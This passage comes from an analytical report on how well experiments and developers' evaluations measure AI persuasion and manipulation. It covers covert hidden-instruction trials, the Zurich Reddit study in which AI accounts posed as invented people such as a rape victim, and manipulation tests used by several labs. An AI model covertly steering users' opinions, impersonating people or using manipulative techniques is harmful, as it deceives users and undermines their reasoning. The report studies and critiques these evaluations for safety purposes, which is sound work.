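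Missed exposure explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met the argument by 51 percentage points. (The 60% figure is higher because it counts any mention of basic income.) If those people had moved as far as people in the overt group, the average covert effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 standard deviations, but it was 0.034. The complier effect, which is the effect on the people the argument reached, was 0.068. So missed exposure accounts for roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the weaker response of people who did hear the argument accounts for roughly a factor of five.

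The response was weaker partly because the covert argument was so short. In a typical conversation where the assistant raised basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Timing also contributed, since the overt group answered minutes after their conversation, while someone in the covert group might have read a couple of sentences a month earlier. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the complier effect was 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt effect. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this causally, because they chose the comparison after seeing the data and people's own behaviour determined who was in it. But it suggests that the gap would be smaller if both effects were measured equally soon after the conversations.

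The overt figure may also include some experimenter demand. People rated the overt chatbot as more likely to be trying to persuade them than the placebo chatbot, by 1.55 standard deviations, so many could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. Because the covert effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so the experiment can't show how much of the overt effect lasted.

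A bad choice of model is a less likely explanation, because single conversations about basic income with the same two models shifted attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations compared with a placebo in a separate experiment with 1,000 people. Before the main trial, the researchers also tested hidden instructions on their own service by paying people to discuss social media with it. An assistant secretly told to stress the benefits of social media for mental health moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with one told to be balanced. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks, and by nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. A hidden instruction can therefore change opinions when people are sure to discuss the topic.

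### Predicting who will hear the argument

The researchers also tried to predict who would hear the argument most often. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to the assistant, with the covert instruction added, and counted how often it brought up basic income. These forecasts were good. During the trial, the third of the covert group predicted to hear the argument most often averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third.

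However, the covert effect was no larger for people with more predicted openings. It changed by −0.003 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.038) for each standard deviation of predicted openings. A company that used such forecasts to choose its targets, and judged its success by the number of persuasive conversations, would think it had more than doubled its influence when it had only predicted exposure.

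Extra exposure may still have an effect despite this result. People in the covert group had about 1.2 persuasive conversations on average, for an effect of 0.034. If each conversation added the same amount, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third. If the forecasts were roughly normally distributed, that difference is equivalent to a slope of about 0.014, well inside the confidence interval. The trial was large enough to show that the forecasts predicted exposure, but too small to detect a difference that small. People who often talk about money and work may also have firmer views on basic income, which would hide some of the effect of hearing more arguments.

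For a similar reason, the weekly surveys are weak evidence that the effects of covert arguments don't build up over time. None of the surveys detected an effect, but much of the exposure came in the last three weeks.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which a journal published in 2026, apply this to chatbots. They argue that most studies measure only acceptance, because a survey experiment guarantees that people receive the message. The number of people a campaign wins over depends on both steps:

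people won over = people approached × share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

To estimate the middle term, the researchers ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, or about 0.9%. For the last term, they used a survey experiment in which a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points five weeks later. If a campaign showed the advertisement to 130 million American adults, about half of the total, the estimate would be:

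130,000,000 × (73 / 8,253) × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 people

That could decide a close election, but it is fewer than one in 2,000 of the people approached. If a better chatbot doubled the effect on those who talk to it, the total would only double, to about 115,000 people, and more than 99% of the campaign's audience would still never talk to it.

The calculation also assumes that people who respond to an advertisement react like paid survey participants, which may not be true. The researchers noticed that survey participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came from the advertisement. The calculation multiplies a share measured in one group by an effect measured in another, which is the same kind of shortcut that Jun and Lee criticised in the persuasion rate.

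Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each person won over, compared with $100 for a conventional video advertisement. These estimates depend heavily on how far survey results carry over to real life. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain outside the survey. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per person, so the chatbot's apparent advantage comes from these assumptions. Later survey experiments, in which newer chatbots beat campaign videos, strengthen the case that people accept the message once they receive it, but they don't show that people are more likely to receive it.

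### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich took a different approach by entering conversations that people had already started. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team secretly used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts. The team's short report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives these results:

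| Who wrote the comment | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with only the post | 16.8% |
| AI with the poster's inferred age, sex, politics and other traits | 18.0% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% |

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI versions, so differences in their results are evidence of cause and effect. The inferred traits made no detectable difference, in line with the small effects of personalisation in other experiments.

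The comparison with human commenters is much weaker, because nobody randomly assigned posts to an AI or a human. The AI accounts skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events, usually replied within about 15 minutes, and posted the best of 16 drafts. Human commenters answered whichever posts they liked, whenever they saw them. The team reports that the advantage remained after adjusting for how quickly a comment appeared, but other differences between the posts could still matter. At most, the comparison shows that AI comments can earn deltas at a much higher rate than the average human comment in a real forum.

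The number of deltas an AI earns can also overstate how many minds it changed. Suppose 30 of 100 posters would have changed their view after reading the human comments alone. An AI comment then appears early in each discussion and earns 17 deltas, but 12 of them come from people whom a human would have convinced later. The AI has changed only the other five minds. To measure its influence, the researchers would have had to leave a random share of suitable posts without an AI comment and compare how often posters changed their view in each group.

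The researchers also dropped posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If an unconvincing or irritating reply made someone more likely to delete their post, excluding deleted posts would have inflated the AI's success rate. If the three AI groups were of similar size and none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, including those posts would lower the AI's overall rate from about 15% to about 7%, although the human rate might also change if the same rule applied to it.

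People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want to hear counterarguments, so the experiment there studied people who had chosen to be open to persuasion. Although it took place in the real world, it provides little evidence about someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and gets an opinion about taxes. Like a survey experiment, it mostly measured whether people accepted arguments they were already paying attention to.

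The posters had agreed to hear arguments, but not to take part in an experiment or to hear from machines. Some AI accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. According to Retraction Watch, the researchers did not follow recommendations from the university's ethics committee, and the study's leader received a formal warning. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the team apologised, decided not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data.

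The lack of consent also damaged the evidence. Because the experiment was secret, the team could not ask posters how strongly they held their views before and after, or check months later whether a change had lasted. They had to rely on deltas. Other researchers can't check how the deletions affected the result, because the work is unpublished and the data are out of use. As a compromise, Velez and colleagues used participants who had agreed to take part in a study and knew they might encounter persuasive information, but did not know which topic it would concern.

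### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because the experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation starts, and such conversations are rare. They cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Only about 0.5% of those conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Simon likewise thinks it is harder to get people's attention than to persuade them once they are listening.

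In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms and finds hardly any. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters provides useful evidence about exposure. Of the voters it texted, 1.7% replied, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 of the voters contacted.

Tadepalli's argument from the election results is less convincing. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising but did about four points worse in key races than the polls had predicted. Nobody knows how they would have done without the advertisements. If the advertisements won them one point while something else lost them five, the results would look the same. An effect as small as the covert one in the field experiment would be impossible to see in an election where the polls were off by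 four points.

The field experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. Its instruction was deliberately restrained, it tested one issue, and the models had no special training in persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that such training could make a model as much as 51% more persuasive. An increase of that size would raise the covert effect only from 0.034 to about 0.05, but a company could also have its chatbot raise the topic more often, argue at greater length, or cite slanted sources. Participants had used the service for only a month before the trial began, and the warning about persuasive information may have made them more cautious than ordinary users.

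But other features of the trial made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers picked an issue on which people hold their views loosely, paid participants to use the service regularly, and changed the service to create more chances to persuade them. They would expect an even smaller effect in a heated election.

More forceful persuasion would also be easier to notice. Even with the restrained instruction, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These differences were each 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. The covert group did not send detectably fewer messages during the trial, but participants were being paid to use the service, so it remains unclear how many users a company would lose.

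Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that experiments may not show everything a model can do, partly for ethical reasons. Linch considers the Reddit experiment more realistic because the accounts posted lies, and someone using AI for harmful persuasion would not follow a university's rules either. That is a good reason to worry about tactics excluded from trials with consenting participants, but it doesn't fix the problems with the comparison to human commenters. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of AI persuasion in the real world than to the experiments.

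The two readings partly concern different dangers. The covert effect is more relevant when a company quietly changes a general-purpose chatbot's instructions, though even a tiny average effect can matter across tens of millions of users. The overt effect is more relevant when a swindler already has the victim's attention. Neither figure measures the influence of a chatbot that someone has confided in for years.

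A further trial could narrow the disagreement by randomly varying how forcefully the assistant argues, from an occasional remark to a sustained case. It would cover several issues, and users would be free to leave. Comparing the groups would show how much each increase in forcefulness adds to the assistant's influence and how many users it drives away. The researchers would also have to survey the users who left, to avoid dropout bias.

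## What do developers' and regulators' manipulation tests establish?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has used it for eight weeks, and they can't judge from an average effect of a few points whether it is dangerous. Some set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and test whether new models reach it. Their evidence ranges from trials with hundreds of people to word games between two AI models.

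### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, in September 2025. Version 3.1 of the policy (Google DeepMind, 2026) defines the threshold as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to the point where it could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale compared with a baseline without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

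No experiment can measure harm on that scale, so Google DeepMind assesses models in stages. It measures a model's effect on people and compares the result with an "alert threshold", set below the dangerous level as a safety margin. If the model reaches the threshold, experts assess how close it is to the dangerous level. If it doesn't, the company considers the risk acceptable and assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will be safe too.

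Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study in which 610 people in the United Kingdom either chatted with an AI model or read arguments on cards, the baseline that Akbulut and colleagues also used. Researchers instructed the model to win people over and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did significantly better than the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and neither came near the alert threshold.

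These results are good evidence that the models influenced participants more than the cards did. The verdict about severe harm is a judgement, because paid volunteers had one conversation with little at stake, whereas the threshold concerns systematic changes in high-stakes settings. Outsiders also can't check the comparison with the alert threshold, because Google DeepMind doesn't give its value.

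Alert thresholds can also change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind then revised its framework to better reflect real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new threshold, although it scored higher on some biology tests. The company kept its safeguards in place. The revision may well have been an improvement, but publishing thresholds before testing would let outsiders judge whether a later change suited the developer.

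Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is unusual in reporting a figure for belief change. The model's largest odds ratio, compared with a baseline without AI, was 3.6, which is below the alert threshold. If 31% of people changed sides after reading the cards, as in Akbulut's policy experiments, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 62% did so after the chat. If only 5% changed sides after reading the cards, about 16% would have done so after the chat. A model can therefore change far more people's minds than the cards do without triggering an alert.

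Google DeepMind has since given the subject more space. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 11 pages to assessing the model against the manipulation threshold, compared with about five for the main threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### "No more persuasive than the previous model"

A new model that is no more persuasive than its predecessor may still be very persuasive. The Gemini 3 Pro trial found no clear difference between the two models, which bears on whether the release adds risk. But both models clearly outperformed the cards, which bears on whether the new model can influence people at all.

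The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the models. Google DeepMind reports 421 people in the chat condition. Even if each model had that many, a difference in yes-or-no outcomes near 50% would have to be about 10 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the 421 people were split equally between the two models, the difference would have to be about 14 points. A trial can show that a model is no more persuasive than the last one only if its confidence interval excludes every increase large enough to matter.

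Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest odds ratio was the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, but this isn't strong evidence that the two models are equally persuasive. Each ratio is the highest of several, so they may come from different outcomes, and chance may have inflated both.

### OpenAI's persuasion tests

OpenAI included persuasion among the severe risks in its Preparedness Framework from December 2023 until April 2025. For GPT-4o in 2024, it surveyed more than 3,800 people to compare the model's voice with human audio clips and conversations. For later models it relied on cheaper tests, three of which became well known.

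In the ChangeMyView comparison, a model replied to posts from the Reddit forum of that name. Human raters scored its replies and real human ones from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, without knowing which were which. OpenAI reported the chance that a random model reply would score higher than a random human one. The o1 model and others of its time scored in roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies, below the 95th percentile that OpenAI treated as clearly superhuman.

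People took part, but nobody measured whether they changed their minds. Raters judged how convincing a reply seemed, and the people who had posted the original opinions never saw the model's replies. The human replies provided a baseline for the ratings, but there was no comparison with what people would have believed without the model's replies. The later Zurich experiment on the same forum at least recorded whether real posters said they had changed their view.

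In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another, usually GPT-4o, which has been told it has $100 and may donate some. OpenAI recorded how often the con artist received a payment and what share of the money it got. GPT-4.5 was paid especially often because it asked for only two or three dollars, but it collected less money than some other models, so the models ranked differently on the two scores.

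The game also had no control condition. Suppose a con artist receives money in 50 games out of 100, but GPT-4o would have given money in 45 of them to a partner who simply asked. The con artist's tactics would account for only five payments. Adding a partner that asks politely, or only makes small talk, would help measure how often GPT-4o gives money without those tactics, but the target would still be a language model rather than a person.

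In MakeMeSay, the attacker has to get another model, the target, to say a secret codeword without using the word first. The attacker loses if the target guesses the codeword or doesn't say it within a set number of turns. An attacker whose word is "bicycle" might steer the conversation towards commuting. Winning depends partly on predicting what the target will say about a topic, and doesn't require changing the target's beliefs. The test had no control conversation to show how often the word would come up by chance.

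### How a low score becomes a claim of low risk

xAI, the company that develops Grok, still uses MakeMeSay. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI calls the game a particularly simple test of manipulation and concludes from the poor result that Grok 4.20 doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

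That conclusion would follow only if models that fail to extract the codeword in the game also fail to persuade people, and Grok 4 is a counterexample. It scored low on the game, but it moved policy opinions by about 12 percentage points in Chen and colleagues' placebo-controlled experiment and was among the more effective promoters of conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' study.

Less reassuringly, the same document reports an automated audit in which Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of cases when its instructions encouraged it, up from 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to better instruction-following. The audit covers misuse in general, but a company that wanted a manipulative chatbot could give it this kind of instruction.

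### OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for models and users and by investigating misuse, such as influence operations. Later that year it announced that its standard safety tests for new models would cover emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. These tests check whether a model's replies encourage such attachment, but they don't measure whether users become attached.

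Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, but considered the capability too poorly understood to make commitments about it. In its release tests from 2025, an AI auditor places the model in invented situations, and another AI scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving the user. xAI built its own audit on Petri, Anthropic's tool for running such audits.

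The table compares tests from these developers. The Google DeepMind rows cover Gemini 3 Pro, not the later Gemini 4 Argon. "None reported" means that the developer did not report any public registration of the plan.

| Test | Did people take part? | Baseline | Registered plan | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's trial of Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, 610 | One-sided cards, and the previous model | None reported | Influence beyond that of the cards |
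| Google DeepMind's count of manipulative techniques | Partly: it used simulated users and transcripts from the trial | The model told only to help, and the previous model | None reported | Willingness |
| Outside testers' prompts for Gemini 3 Pro | No, about 75,000 prompts | None reported | None reported | Willingness to give harmful answers |
| xAI's MakeMeSay | No, the target was Grok 3 Mini | The score of Grok 4 | None reported | Influence on another model's words, but not on people |
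| OpenAI's emotional-reliance tests | No | Earlier models | None reported | Willingness |
| Anthropic's automated audits | No, an AI plays the user | Earlier models | None reported | Willingness |

None of these tests measures prediction skill separately from influence. MakeMeSay may reward prediction, but a win doesn't show whether the attacker predicted the other model's words or influenced them.

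The two Google DeepMind tests show why influence and willingness need separate measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to manipulate and when told only to help. The company found no evidence that this made it more effective, although a trial of this size could have missed a moderate increase. The Attempt to Persuade Eval also measures willingness. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that newer GPT and Claude models were less willing to attempt such persuasion than earlier ones, while Gemini had become more willing.

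### Why developers use cheaper tests

One reason to avoid human trials is ethical. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't justify causing real harm in an experiment, so they measured low-stakes changes and treated them as a warning sign. For the same reason, researchers can't directly test whether a model could talk someone out of their savings or into violence. They can test whether it would comply with a request to try, which puts no one at risk.

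They also point out that, before a release, what a model writes is easier to measure reliably than how it will affect its future users. But their experiments did not find a consistent relationship between manipulative writing and changes in belief, so monitoring the writing alone isn't yet justified. They consider manipulative attempts harmful in themselves, because an attempt aims to undermine a person's reasoning even if it fails. On that view, tests of a model's willingness to manipulate are worth running whether or not they predict influence.

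Frequent releases also make it hard to test every model fully. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists seven Gemini cards published or updated between July and September 2026. A full human trial for each model would mean recruiting hundreds or thousands of people every few weeks. The company therefore requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, but repeats it for later versions only if they have improved enough to cast doubt on the earlier conclusion. It may use lighter tests to decide whether they have.

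Developers assess some models using only another model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* bases its safety assessment of Gemini 3.5 Live Translate on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company's most capable model at the time. That seems reasonable for a translation tool, which has little opportunity to argue for anything. It would be less convincing for a voice assistant, because a text trial can't measure how much a friendly voice adds to the assistant's influence.

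### What European law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain AI systems but doesn't set a test for manipulation. The main ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The distortion must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

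Article 5 refers to a decision that someone "would not have otherwise taken," and a controlled trial is the best way to estimate that counterfactual. But researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in a trial, so the link to harm needs other evidence, such as complaints or records of losses. A developer's score on a manipulation test therefore doesn't show whether a product complies with Article 5.

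The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers testing more directly. It is a voluntary way for developers to show they meet the Act's requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must assess harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks, define measurable risk levels, and report their evidence to the EU's AI Office. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore committed to assessing manipulation in Europe, even though neither had a threshold for it in its own framework.

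The Code calls for rigorous evaluations but lets developers choose the method, including human studies, simulations and benchmarks. It doesn't require a placebo group or public registration. It also allows a lighter assessment for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and developers can use benchmark scores as part of the evidence for this. If the benchmark is a game like MakeMeSay, a model could qualify even if it is much better at persuading people than the model already assessed.

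The Code's description of harmful manipulation includes personalised targeting, which the developers' tests largely leave out. Google DeepMind's trial assigned participants to conditions, and the game xAI uses gives every attacker the same opponent. Neither test lets a model search a population for the people most likely to give in.
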